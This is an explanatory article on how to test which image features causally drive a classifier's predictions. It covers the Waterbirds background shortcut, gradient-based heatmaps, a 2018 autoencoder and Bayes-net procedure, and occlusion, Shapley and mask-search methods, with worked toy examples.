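# Showing which image features cause a classifier's prediction

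## What it means for an image feature to cause a prediction

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, without anyone writing down the rules they end up with. A network may classify a waterbird correctly because of the shape of its bill or because of the lake behind it. Anyone who wants to use the classifier on new pictures needs to know which, since the lake will not always be there. Researchers usually answer with a heatmap laid over the image, but a region can be bright for reasons unrelated to what caused the prediction.

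### From pixels to a class score

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, each layer slides small filters over the grid and records how strongly each filter responds at each place. These responses are called activations, and the grid of responses from one filter is a feature map. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50, a standard network that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and shrinks it in stages to 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a block of 32 by 32 pixels, but only roughly, because pixels outside the block also affect it. The network then averages each feature map down to one number. For each class, a last layer multiplies the 2,048 averages by learned weights and adds them up to get a class score (also called a logit).

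A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all classes. Two classes with scores of 5 and 3 get probabilities of about 88% and 12%. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses the scores instead, because the probability of one class can rise when only the scores of the others fall. The same problem arises when measuring causes, since a region that lowers the "landbird" score without changing the "waterbird" score would look like evidence for "waterbird" on the probability scale.

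Vision transformers compute the same kind of score differently. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that cuts the image into square patches (196 of them, if the image is 224 pixels wide and the patches 16), turns each patch into a vector called a token, and adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's position. An extra token, the class token, belongs to no patch. In every layer, an operation called self-attention lets each token take in information from all the others. After the last layer, the classification layer takes only the class token as input. Patch tokens still correspond to places in the image, but more loosely than features in a convolutional network do, because information from opposite corners can mix in the first layer.

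### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a dataset with a misleading cue built into it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set they put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's activations, lists the training counts:

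| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that ignored the bird and used only the background would get 4,555 of these 4,795 images right, or 95%. The background is thus a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. When Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-50 on the set, its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the four groups weighted by their share of the training data, but its accuracy on the worst group was only 60.0%. *AIM* (2025), a paper on training networks to mask out irrelevant regions, describes a harsher version in which bird and background agree in every training image, so nothing in the training labels favours one cue over the other.

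The gap between 97.3% and 60.0% is good evidence that the background matters to this network, especially because the researchers chose the backgrounds themselves. It does not measure how much the water contributed to the score of any particular image.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Take the statement "the classifier uses water". Someone who makes it may have evidence for any of three claims:

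- Water goes with the label "waterbird" in the data. This is a fact about the dataset, and it would hold if no network existed.
- Water can be read from the activations. Given only the numbers inside the network, a second, simple classifier (a probe) can tell whether the image contains water.
- Altering the water changes the class score.

Only the third claim is causal. The second is often mistaken for it because it concerns the network's insides, but a network can carry information that its last layers ignore. The section on measuring how much a concept moves the output gives real cases. Even the second claim is easy to get wrong. *SwordBench* needed concept vectors for "land" and "water", which are directions in the space of activations that represent the two backgrounds. Naively sampled example images produced vectors that lined up with the bird instead. *SwordBench* fixed this by holding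 the bird type constant, contrasting landbirds on land with landbirds on water, and doing the same for waterbirds.

The causal claim is about the classifier's prediction, not the image's true label. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the input always causes the prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat the input as a cause of the true label. Painting a lake behind a sparrow may cause the classifier to output "waterbird" without changing the bird's species.

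### Intervention and causal effect

An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest alone. Bjøru and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stress that this breaks the link between the variable and whatever normally determines it, which distinguishes intervening from observing. If we only observe, we have to look at images that already lack water, and those differ in other ways too, especially in the birds they contain. We can intervene by removing the water from one image and running the network again.

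The causal effect is the change in the class score that results. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write it for an image *x* and a cue *q* as

Δ = (score of the class on *x*) − (score of the same class on *x* with *q* removed).

A positive value means that the cue supported the class. The predicted label need not change, since a cue can add a lot to a score that was high enough without it. Wang and Lu keep only pairs of images in which the effect exceeds a threshold, and discard pairs in which the edit failed, altered other content or left conspicuous artefacts. With such faulty edits, the number the subtraction gives is no longer the effect of the cue.

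A toy model makes the distinction concrete. Let the score for "waterbird" be

score = 3 × (bird shape) + 2 × (water),

where each term is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. Reeds grow in 95% of the water images and in none of the land images, and they do not appear in the formula. An image with all three features scores 5. Without the water it scores 3, so the effect of water is 2. Without the reeds it still scores 5, so their effect is zero.

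Yet reeds predict the label well. If backgrounds follow the 95% rule of Waterbirds, reeds appear with about 90% of waterbirds and fewer than 5% of landbirds. Reeds also predict the score. Waterbird images with reeds all score 5, and those without reeds average just under 4, because about half of them have no water either. An analyst comparing the two sets would attribute a full point of the score to the reeds. Suppose the model also had an internal unit that switched on for reeds but had a weight of zero in the sum. A probe could then detect reeds perfectly from the activations, but removing the reeds from an image would still not change its score.

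Two further terms concern the decision rather than the score. A feature is necessary for a prediction if the prediction goes away when the feature does. It is sufficient if its presence is enough to produce the prediction. Both depend on where the cut-off for "waterbird" lies, as the toy model shows:

| What the image contains | Score | Cut-off 1.5 | Cut-off 2.5 | Cut-off 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
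| Bird shape, water, reeds | 5 | waterbird | waterbird | waterbird |
| Bird shape, reeds | 3 | waterbird | waterbird | landbird |
| Water, reeds | 2 | waterbird | landbird | landbird |
| Reeds | 0 | landbird | landbird | landbird |

With a cut-off of 1.5, bird shape and water are each sufficient and neither is necessary. With a cut-off of 4, both are necessary and neither is sufficient. With a cut-off of 2.5, bird shape is necessary and sufficient and water is neither, although water supplies two of the five points. Water adds 2 to the score whatever the cut-off, which is a reason to report effects on scores as well as changes of label.

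Because real images vary, sufficiency is a probability. Bjøru and colleagues define it as the probability that adding the feature would produce the prediction, in cases where both are absent. A cruder test keeps only the feature. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) includes such a test on 1,000 Waterbirds images, replacing the discarded part of each image with its mean colour. The classifier was 84.7% accurate on its full input, 84.1% on the bird regions alone and 61.3% on the background alone.

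The results by group show that the background matters, even though removing it barely changed average accuracy. Without the background, accuracy fell by about nine points in each of the two groups where it had been highest, and rose by seven or eight in the other two. This is what one would expect if the background had been helping where it agreed with the bird and hurting where it did not, and the two effects nearly cancelled in the average. The conclusion that the bird is nearly sufficient also needs a caveat, because the "bird regions" came from masks that the model itself had retained and were not an independent outline of the bird.

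### What a gradient measures

Removing each region of an image in turn requires running the network many times. Most of the familiar heatmaps use gradients instead. The gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes as the pixel's value changes, and one backward pass through the network computes this rate for every pixel.

Simonyan and colleagues built the simplest such map. They started from a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixel values and the size of each weight measures its pixel's importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function can approximate it near a given image, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the pixel values. Their map shows the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel. A small change to a bright pixel would change the score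 a lot, but the map doesn't show in which direction because it uses absolute values.

A gradient is a causal quantity, then, but it describes the effect of a very small intervention. In the toy model this makes no difference, because the slopes are 3, 2 and 0 everywhere. In a real network, the slopes can change with the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the simple example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Suppose the input is the amount of water, and an image has an amount of 2. The gradient there is zero because slightly more or less water doesn't change the output, but removing all the water would lower the output from 1 to 0. A gradient map would therefore leave the lake dark, even though the score depends entirely on it.

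Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by adding up gradients along a path. One starts from a baseline image, usually black, and blends it in small steps into the real one. For a pixel with value xᵢ and baseline value x′ᵢ the attribution is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where F is the network's output and α runs from the baseline (0) to the image (1). In practice 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough. The attributions of all pixels add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), the effect of replacing the whole image with the baseline. How to divide that total among the pixels is less clear-cut when they interact. If the output is the smaller of two inputs, which go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients credits the first input with everything, while another established method, the Shapley value, splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan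 and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems "somewhat subjective". They argued for their method from axioms that any attribution ought to satisfy. Others later found counterexamples to the claim that only integrated gradients satisfies them, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, supplied new sets of axioms that do single it out within a class of methods. No axiom settles whether black is the right comparison. With a black baseline the first factor in the formula is zero for any black pixel, so the black plumage of a cormorant gets no credit however much the network depends on it.

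Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) takes gradients with respect to the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. It averages the gradient of the class score over all cells of a feature map, which gives that map a single weight. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result over the image. The resulting map is coarse (14 by 14 cells in the paper's main networks) and omits regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues call the weights a partial linearisation of the rest of the network, so Grad-CAM shares the pixel gradient's limitation to small changes. They also found that the maps look much like those obtained by covering parts of the image, and take far less computation. Grad-CAM is therefore a sensible way to choose where to intervene, but a resemblance found on some images can't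 replace intervening on the image being explained.

### What is easy and what is hard about experimenting on a network

A neural network is much easier to study causally than most things. A doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it, but a researcher can run the same image through a trained classifier twice, change a single number anywhere between the pixels and the score on the second run, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. In *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) note that a network's structure and weights are already a complete causal model of it for anyone with full access to its internals.

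They also explain that this model is of little use as an explanation because its variables are individual neurons, while a person wants to ask about a head or a lake. Somebody has to choose larger variables and connect them to the numbers inside the network, and if they choose poorly, the answer can be correct without addressing the person's question. Identifying a variable by its location alone is not enough either. Wang and Lu replaced the activations at a cue's original position with those from an image that lacked the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the score in early layers, but not in later layers, because the cue's influence had by then spread to other positions.

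The other difficulty is choosing what to put in place of the removed feature. Blacking out a lake leaves a black shape, which is itself a feature. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that the score may then drop simply because the network saw no such picture in training. This problem is easier to avoid with Waterbirds, where the same bird can be pasted onto a different scene. Most photographs can't be edited this way, so the result depends partly on the replacement value chosen. The same problem arises when changing activations inside the network. Activations in a layer vary together in complicated ways, and Harradon and colleagues point out that setting some of them by hand can produce a combination that no image would produce. The output is then a poor guide to how the network treats real images.

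## A complete procedure from 2018, step by step

Harradon and colleagues, who described the difficulty of choosing variables larger than a neuron, also proposed a way to choose them. The explainable-AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded their work at Charles River Analytics, an American research company. Their procedure starts with a trained classifier and ends with pictures of the features that affect its output. Researchers now do most of the steps differently, but the 2018 version is a useful introduction to each of them.

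### Learning the features

Harradon and colleagues argue that the network's own feature maps are not special as a choice of variables. If two extra layers are inserted into a network and the second exactly undoes the first, the output stays the same for every image, but the activations between the two layers are a different mixture of the old ones. Since many mixtures work equally well, the researchers looked for one that a person could interpret. They wanted a small number of features that together keep all the information the classifier needs, with each feature confined to connected areas that have a consistent look.

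To find the features, the researchers trained autoencoders. An autoencoder is a small network with an encoder that compresses its input into a code and a decoder that rebuilds the input from the code. Here the input is the activations of one layer of the classifier. Like the activations, the code is a stack of grids, called coded feature images, and each grid records where one learned feature appears and how strongly. The researchers placed three or four autoencoders evenly along the convolutional layers. They trained the shallowest first, inserted it into the classifier, and then trained the next.

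Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ(shallow) × L(shallow) + λ(deep) × L(deep) + λ(interpretability) × L(interpretability).

Here, *a* is the original activations, *â* is the decoder's version of them, and *r* is the rest of the network, which turns activations into class probabilities.

- The shallow loss, |*â* − *a*|₁, adds up the absolute differences between the original and the rebuilt activations.
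- The deep loss, KL(*r*(*a*) ‖ *r*(*â*)), compares the class probabilities without and with the autoencoder.
- The interpretability loss has a sparsity term, which pushes most of the code to zero, a total-variation term, which penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring cells, and a cross-entropy term. Together they favour smooth features that are independent of one another.

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all classes of *p* × ln(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability without the autoencoder and *q* the probability with it. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If there are two classes and the autoencoder shifts "pedestrian" from 0.9 to 0.8, the divergence is about 0.04, while a shift from 0.9 to 0.5 gives about 0.37.

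The deep loss gets by far the largest weight and the shallow loss a light one, so the decoder can alter the activations a little as long as the output stays the same. This leaves more room for a smooth and sparse code. An autoencoder that had to reproduce every activation exactly would use much of its code for detail that the classifier doesn't use. The researchers tuned the weights in factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable", so the resulting features depend partly on their judgement of what looks interpretable.

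The procedure builds on *Embedding Deep Networks into Visual Explanations* (Qi, Khorram and Li, 2017). Qi and colleagues compressed a layer near the output into a few features whose weighted sum imitates the score of one class. Because a single feature equal to the score would imitate it perfectly but explain nothing, they also required the features to rebuild part of the layer's activations. A weighted sum is too simple for early layers, where the activations mostly register edges. The deep loss avoids this problem by running the rest of the network on the rebuilt activations.

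Matching the output has its own risk. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used the same kind of loss to train sparse autoencoders (a later type, with more features than the layer has units) on the language model GPT-2 small. The outputs stayed close to the original, but the activations in later layers differed from the original ones much more than with autoencoders trained only to rebuild activations. The network may have reached the same answer by a different route, which would make the learned features a poor guide to how it usually gets there. Braun and colleagues added a penalty on differences in later layers, which removed most of the extra difference. In the 2018 procedure, only the lightly weighted shallow loss discourages this problem, and Harradon and colleagues did not report how well it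 worked.

### Intervening on them

With the autoencoders in place, the researchers ran images through the network many times. On each run, they independently set each coded feature image to zero with a probability of 0.1 and recorded the resulting values. Zeroing a feature image removes that feature everywhere in the picture, and the change affects all later layers. For the 14 features in their published table, an average of 1.4 features are zeroed per run, and none are zeroed in about 23% of runs.

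They zeroed codes instead of raw activations because a trained decoder should turn even an altered code into activations that a real image could produce. This is plausible, but the decoder was trained only on codes from unaltered runs, and zeroing one feature in the code for a pedestrian may produce a code unlike any of them.

Zero is a questionable replacement value. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, calls it arbitrary because there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral state. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) warns that zeroing can take a model well outside its usual range, and favours averages or values from other inputs. The objection is weaker for sparse codes, where zero is common, than for raw activations. Still, Harradon and colleagues tried only zero. Their codes were whole grids, and they had no description of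 which other grids would be realistic.

### Fitting a causal model

The researchers next reduced each run to a short list of values. They dropped features whose codes hardly varied, averaged each remaining grid to one number (mean-pooling), and sorted the numbers into two bins, in effect "low" and "high". They then fitted a causal Bayes net, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The arrows follow the order of the layers, with each feature depending on all the features of the previous autoencoder and those of the first autoencoder depending on the image's label.

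Harradon and colleagues simplified so much to limit the size of the tables. A feature with ten two-valued causes needs a table of 1,024 rows, and with three values per cause it would need 59,049. They also found that two bins were enough to maximise the probability of the data under their model. But that result only concerns fit, and averaging had already discarded a lot of information. A head-like pattern on a person's shoulders now counts the same as one in a hedge, and a strong response in a few cells can have the same average as a weak response in many.

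The lost detail also makes the arrows less reliable. In a plain stack of layers like VGG16, each layer's activations depend only on the layer before. But the two-valued summaries of those activations may not depend only on the previous layer's summaries. Two images can have identical highs and lows at one autoencoder but differ in detail the bins left out, and those differences still reach the later layers.

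In the causal graphs, the autoencoders learned the variables, and the order of the layers fixes the arrows. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a review, suggests that the graphs may be hard to trust because an unsupervised autoencoder learned them, but that describes only the variables. It is fair to ask whether those variables correspond to anything a person would recognise.

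### Expected causal effect

The Bayes net supplies the number by which the procedure ranks features. For a feature *i* set to the value xᵢ, and an output *y*,

Effect(xᵢ → y, Z) = P(y | do(xᵢ), Zᵢ) − P(y | Zᵢ).

Here do(xᵢ) marks an intervention, Z is everything one has observed, and Zᵢ is the part of Z that does not lie downstream of the feature. The expected causal effect averages this over the feature's possible values, each weighted by its probability given all the evidence:

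Expected effect = Σ P(Xᵢ = xᵢ | Z) × Effect(xᵢ → y, Z).

The result is easy to misread because the formula compares an intervention with no intervention, rather than "feature present" with "feature absent". Suppose that setting an "outline" feature to high gives a 90% probability of the output "pedestrian", and setting it to low gives 40%. Suppose also that the feature is high in 60% of images and that nothing else influences both it and the output. The probability without intervention is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 40% = 70%, so setting the feature to high raises the probability by 20 percentage points, and setting it to low reduces it by 30.

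Now suppose we observe that the network did output "pedestrian". The probability that the feature was high is then 0.54/0.70, or about 77%, and the expected effect is 0.77 × 0.2 − 0.23 × 0.3, or about 0.09. The difference between high and low is 0.5. If we swap the 90% and the 40%, so that the outline counts against "pedestrian", the expected effect is still positive, at 0.10. If we have observed nothing, the weights are 60% and 40%, and the expected effect is exactly zero, however strongly the output depends on the feature.

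A value of 0.1 therefore doesn't mean that removing the feature would lower the probability by ten points, and in this example you can't tell from the sign whether the feature supports the class. The measure also uses the probability scale, which has the drawbacks already described for networks with many classes.

### The runs on birds and pedestrians

Harradon and colleagues applied the procedure to three classifiers: VGG19, a network with 19 layers of weights, on photographs of 200 bird species; its 16-layer sibling VGG16 on the Inria pedestrian dataset; and a small network with six convolutional layers on the same pedestrians. They published effects only for VGG16. The strongest feature at each depth, with the weakest listed feature for comparison, came out as follows (level 0 is the shallowest autoencoder):

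| Feature | Expected causal effect | What it appears to register |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4, feature 6 | 0.175 | not shown |
| Level 3, feature 3 | 0.097 | a person's outline |
| Level 2, feature 10 | 0.057 | not shown |
| Level 1, feature 3 | 0.028 | not shown |
| Level 0, feature 27 | 0.017 | not shown |
| Level 3, feature 28 | 0.0007 | feet |

The top value grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2 at each level. Deeper features may matter more because they combine many shallow ones. But we would also expect this pattern if the two-bin summaries lose information at every level, so that an early feature's effect fades as it passes through the Bayes net. The published numbers aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

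To show what a feature responds to, the researchers displayed an image beside its coded feature image and its nearest neighbours in the dataset. The neighbours are the images whose grids for that feature differ least, cell by cell, from the original image's grid. A person then looks for what the pictures have in common. The researchers identified features for head and body colour in the birds this way, and for the outline and feet in the pedestrians. For one pedestrian image, the outline feature had the largest effect, 0.13.

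They concluded that whether feet are visible may not affect the classification much. But the low figure could come from averaging over the whole grid, which gives little weight to an area as small as the feet. The explanation's pictures also leave out the feature with the largest measured effect, 0.175.

Names based on looking at examples are imprecise. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, labelled features of an aircraft classifier in much the same way and found that none of those selected corresponded cleanly to a single part. One feature mostly marked rear landing gear but sometimes marked engines, and its 50 strongest responses all came from Boeing 737s. "Landing gear" and "Boeing 737" would both be defensible names for it, but they would give quite different explanations of a prediction.

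In *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019), the team gave 22 participants a pedestrian classification task with an interface built on such causal models. The participants trusted and accepted the system more, but did not get better at predicting its output.

### Running the network itself

The researchers could have avoided most of the doubts about the Bayes net by measuring the effects directly on the network. They had already run the network with features zeroed at random, which is a randomised experiment. To estimate the effect of zeroing the outline feature, they could have taken the difference between the average output of the runs where it was zeroed and the average of the runs where it was not, without any bins or tables. Activation patching and related methods measure effects directly in this way, and *Mechanistic Interpretability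 of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as a way to check whether changing a component changes the output.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), which looks back on the DARPA project, gives an example where a separate model could be useful. When a vision system misses a pedestrian, a model whose variables are clothing, height and position can be used to work out whether brighter clothing would have helped. That is hard to test in the system itself, which works in pixels. The example does not support using such a model to rank the 2018 features, because those were codes inside the network that the researchers could switch off directly, and had already done so.

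A separate model also needs a test of whether it behaves like the network. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes one called the interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value in the network with the value it takes on another input and checks whether the network's output changes as the simpler model predicts. Harradon and colleagues required their concept-level model to match the network's responses to changes in the input, but they didn't report any measurement of how well it did.

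The most detailed reuse of the method, Yang, Liu and colleagues' *When Causal Intervention Meets Adversarial Examples and Image Masking* (2019), does little to fill the gap. They used the same losses and formula, repeated the VGG19 run on birds, and obtained an expected effect of 0.0076 for one feature. They took this as validation, although the 2018 paper gives no VGG19 figure to compare it with. They also masked 10% of the image area at random, on chest X-rays and other images, and the expected effects usually fell by a factor of a hundred or more. This shows that the measure is sensitive to damage, but random masking can't show whether the regions in a coded feature image are the ones the output depends on.

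Testing whether a displayed region affects the prediction requires altering it and comparing the result with altering another region of the same size. Harradon and colleagues reported no such check, but Sharma did one on the aircraft classifier, using eight features and the 50 image patches to which each responded most. Blurring a block of three by three cells around the patch lowered the correct class's score by 4.50 on average, compared with 1.07 for a random block, and changed the predicted class in 22% of cases, compared with 4.5%. Sharma then set the feature to zero across the whole grid and ran the remaining layers. The score fell by only 0.098 relative to a run with the autoencoder in place and nothing zeroed, and no prediction changed. Blurring the regions therefore affected the classifier far more than removing the individual features that had pointed to them, probably because many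 other features carried evidence from the same places.

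## Finding influential regions by changing pixels

Sharma's blurring test required no access to the aircraft classifier's internals, so anyone who can submit images and read the scores can run a similar test. The tester first divides the image into units, chooses a score to watch, and decides what will replace each unit. They then replace one unit at a time, run the classifier again, and record how much the score changed. Colouring each unit according to its result produces a map. The map shows measured effects, but only for one particular replacement, and most of the difficulty lies in choosing that replacement.

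### Units and scores

The unit to change can be a pixel, a square patch or a segment, meaning a connected area of similar colour or texture. Single pixels rarely work because their neighbours carry almost the same information, so changing one hardly affects the classifier's score. Patches are simple, but a grid may cut a bird's bill in two. Segments follow visible outlines if the segmentation is good. LIME, a popular method, hides random sets of segments and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. It never refines its initial segments. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues note in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2024) that LIME's explanations include irrelevant pixels when those segments are too coarse.

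The score being measured can be the class score, the probability or the margin, which is the score of one class minus that of another. Suppose "waterbird" scores 5 and "landbird" scores 3, and hiding a branch lowers both by 1. The waterbird score falls to 4, but the margin is still 2. The branch supported both classes equally, so it doesn't explain why the network predicted "waterbird" rather than "landbird". Probabilities change little when the network is nearly certain. With two classes, a fall in the margin from 8 to 6 lowers the probability by 0.2 percentage points, while a fall from 1 to −1 lowers it by 46 points. A map drawn from probabilities can therefore make every region of a confidently classified image look unimportant.

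### What to put in place of the pixels

No pixel value represents the absence of information. *Back to the Baseline* (2025), a study of how replacement values affect tests of explanations, used eleven simple replacements, including zero, the dataset's mean colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. Each removes different information from the image and can add new evidence that affects the prediction.

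Black squares can themselves change a prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), researchers blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels in photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. As the black area grew, the predictions of a ResNet-50 drifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the picture. Part of any drop in the original class's score therefore comes from the squares rather than from the loss of what they covered. Black can also remove too little. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) notes that when the fill is a constant colour, a region that already matches it gets a low score however important the region is, as with the black cormorant.

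Vision transformers partly avoid this problem because one can drop a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. The transformer in the 2022 experiments kept predicting something relevant to the image when researchers dropped tokens, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends doing this. However, the remaining tokens still carry their positions, so the network could use the shape of the gap.

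The shape of the removed region can affect the result. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) studies networks that identify individual jaguars. Setting the jaguar's pixels to zero leaves a hole that reveals the animal's pose and the photograph's framing, so a test meant to measure the effect of the background also measures the effect of the silhouette. The researchers filled the hole with generated background instead.

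Filling a region with the mean colour is less conspicuous than filling it with black, but a flat patch still doesn't look like part of a photograph. Wang and Lu had real replacement backgrounds for Waterbirds and used the mean colour only to check how sensitive their results were. Blurring avoids the flat patch but preserves colours and large shapes, so a blurred lake is still a broad blue area.

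*Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence* (2026) compares blurring with mean filling on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise how photographs are composed. Blurring the regions that people had marked as relevant lowered the class score by 1.02, and filling them with the mean lowered it by 2.03. For a random area, the drops were 0.16 and 0.38. Mean filling produced drops about twice as large as blurring, but with both methods, changing the marked regions lowered the score five or six times as much as changing a random area. A comparison with a control region is therefore more stable than the raw drop.

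Comparisons between networks may change with the fill used to replace deleted pixels. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used deletion tests on maps of silicon wafers. When the fill changed from zero to blur, a small vision transformer lost its lead and became one of the two weakest networks. Zero was the better justified fill because it encodes background in a wafer map, whereas in a photograph it is just a dark colour.

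Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the removed region with plausible content. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) supports this method, arguing that masks and blur produce images unlike anything in the dataset. But the model bases the new content on the surroundings. If part of a lake is removed, the model will probably fill it with more lake, and the classifier's score will stay the same even though water matters to the prediction.

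The remaining option is to cut out the subject and paste it onto another photograph. *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark for object detectors, reports that this leaves a thin fringe of the old background and an unnaturally sharp edge. The benchmark trims one pixel from the outline, softens the edge and adjusts the subject's brightness by up to 15%.

Some traces of editing will remain, so the comparison image should have them too. *Noise or Signal* (2020) compares subjects pasted onto random backgrounds with subjects pasted onto backgrounds from their own class. Accuracy differed by 6 to 22 percentage points, depending on the classifier, and pasting can't account for the gap because the subjects in both sets were pasted. *Image Forgery Detection under Generative and Composited Background Replacement* (2026) applies the same idea to single images. One control pastes the subject onto a resampled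 copy of its own photograph. Another passes the photograph through the generator's autoencoder and then restores the subject. If the score changes as much under the control as under the real edit, the change is not evidence that the background matters.

### One region at a time, or many at random

Occlusion, the simplest of these methods, measures the causal effect of one patch at a time. In *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels*, Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia (2026) state that this takes 1 + (L/w)² classifier runs for a square image of side L and square patches of side w. With 16-pixel patches, that is 197 runs for an image 224 pixels wide and 262,145 for one 8,192 pixels wide. They reduce the number of runs by starting with 16 large squares and subdividing only those whose replacement changes the score enough. On microscope slides of a billion pixels or more, their method needed a median of 176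 runs. They warn that it can miss regions whose evidence is also present elsewhere in the image.

An occlusion map can miss important features when any one of them is enough for the prediction. Suppose a classifier's "dog" score is 1 if at least one eye is visible and 0 otherwise. In an image showing both eyes, hiding either eye alone leaves the score at 1, but hiding both lowers it to 0. An occlusion map made with patches too small to cover both eyes would be blank, even though the score depends only on the eyes.

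RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, hides many regions at random on each run and gives every pixel the average score of the runs in which it was visible. If a classifier scores 1 when either eye is visible and 0 otherwise, and each eye is visible half the time, independently of the other, then each eye gets 1 and an ear gets 0.75, so both eyes stand out. Danese and colleagues also compute a version that subtracts the average score of the runs in which the region was hidden, which gives 0.5 for each eye and 0 for the ear.

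Shapley values were devised to divide a payment among people who earned it together. Applied to an image, the method reveals the parts one by one, credits each part with the change in score when it appears, and averages these credits over all possible orders. If either eye alone raises the score by one point and the second adds nothing, whichever eye appears first gets the full point, so each eye averages 0.5. The values always add up to the total change in score from revealing the whole image.

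However, they would be the same for a classifier that needs both eyes, because then the eye that appears last gets the point:

| | Either eye suffices | Both eyes needed | Each eye adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in score when the left eye is hidden | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Fall in score when both are hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score with only the left eye visible | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of each eye | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

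A Shapley map will show that an eye matters to the classifier, but not how covering that eye would change the prediction. Measuring that requires hiding regions both individually and together. In an image of 196 patches, it is feasible to test all 19,110 pairs but not all of the roughly 10⁵⁹ subsets, so practical methods such as KernelSHAP estimate Shapley values from a sample of masks.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in PRUE, a network that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same land, one taken at planting and one at harvest. Hiding areas of complex cultivation in either image had almost no effect, but hiding them in both had a large effect. Tokas and colleagues infer that the network has learned that these areas look different in the two seasons. That may be true, but the measurements establish only that either image alone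 was enough.

### Searching for a mask

Some methods search for the smallest area that lowers the class score when removed, or preserves it when kept alone, instead of scoring regions separately. An early example, meaningful perturbations, represents the area with a mask, a grid of numbers that it adjusts step by step. A later variant, extremal perturbations, fixes the size of the area in advance and searches for the region of that size with the most evidence for the class.

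Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, present a recent method called SEAMS, which looks for pixels sufficient to preserve the network's output. Each pixel has a mask value M between 0 (replace) and 1 (keep), and an adjustable budget α limits how much of the image the mask can keep. The replacement is a mixture of two altered copies of the same image. One is heavily blurred. The other, the distractor, is warped, flipped and recoloured. With a budget of 0.25, a fully replaced pixel is one quarter distractor and three quarters blur. The search minimises

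average of ‖g(altered image) − g(original)‖² + λα,

where g is the output to preserve, such as a class probability, and λ sets the price of a larger budget. The average is over random crops, rotations and colour changes, so that the mask doesn't depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. The researchers ran 2,000 steps per image. Each step uses the gradient of the output with respect to the mask, so SEAMS won't work on a classifier that returns only scores.

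Different networks often needed different regions to preserve their outputs about equally well, which is evidence against treating any one mask as a description of the image. The masks also depend on the distractor that replaces the pixels outside them. It comes from the same image, so a lake outside the mask remains as a blue blur with a distorted lake mixed in. The region SEAMS finds is sufficient when combined with those remnants.

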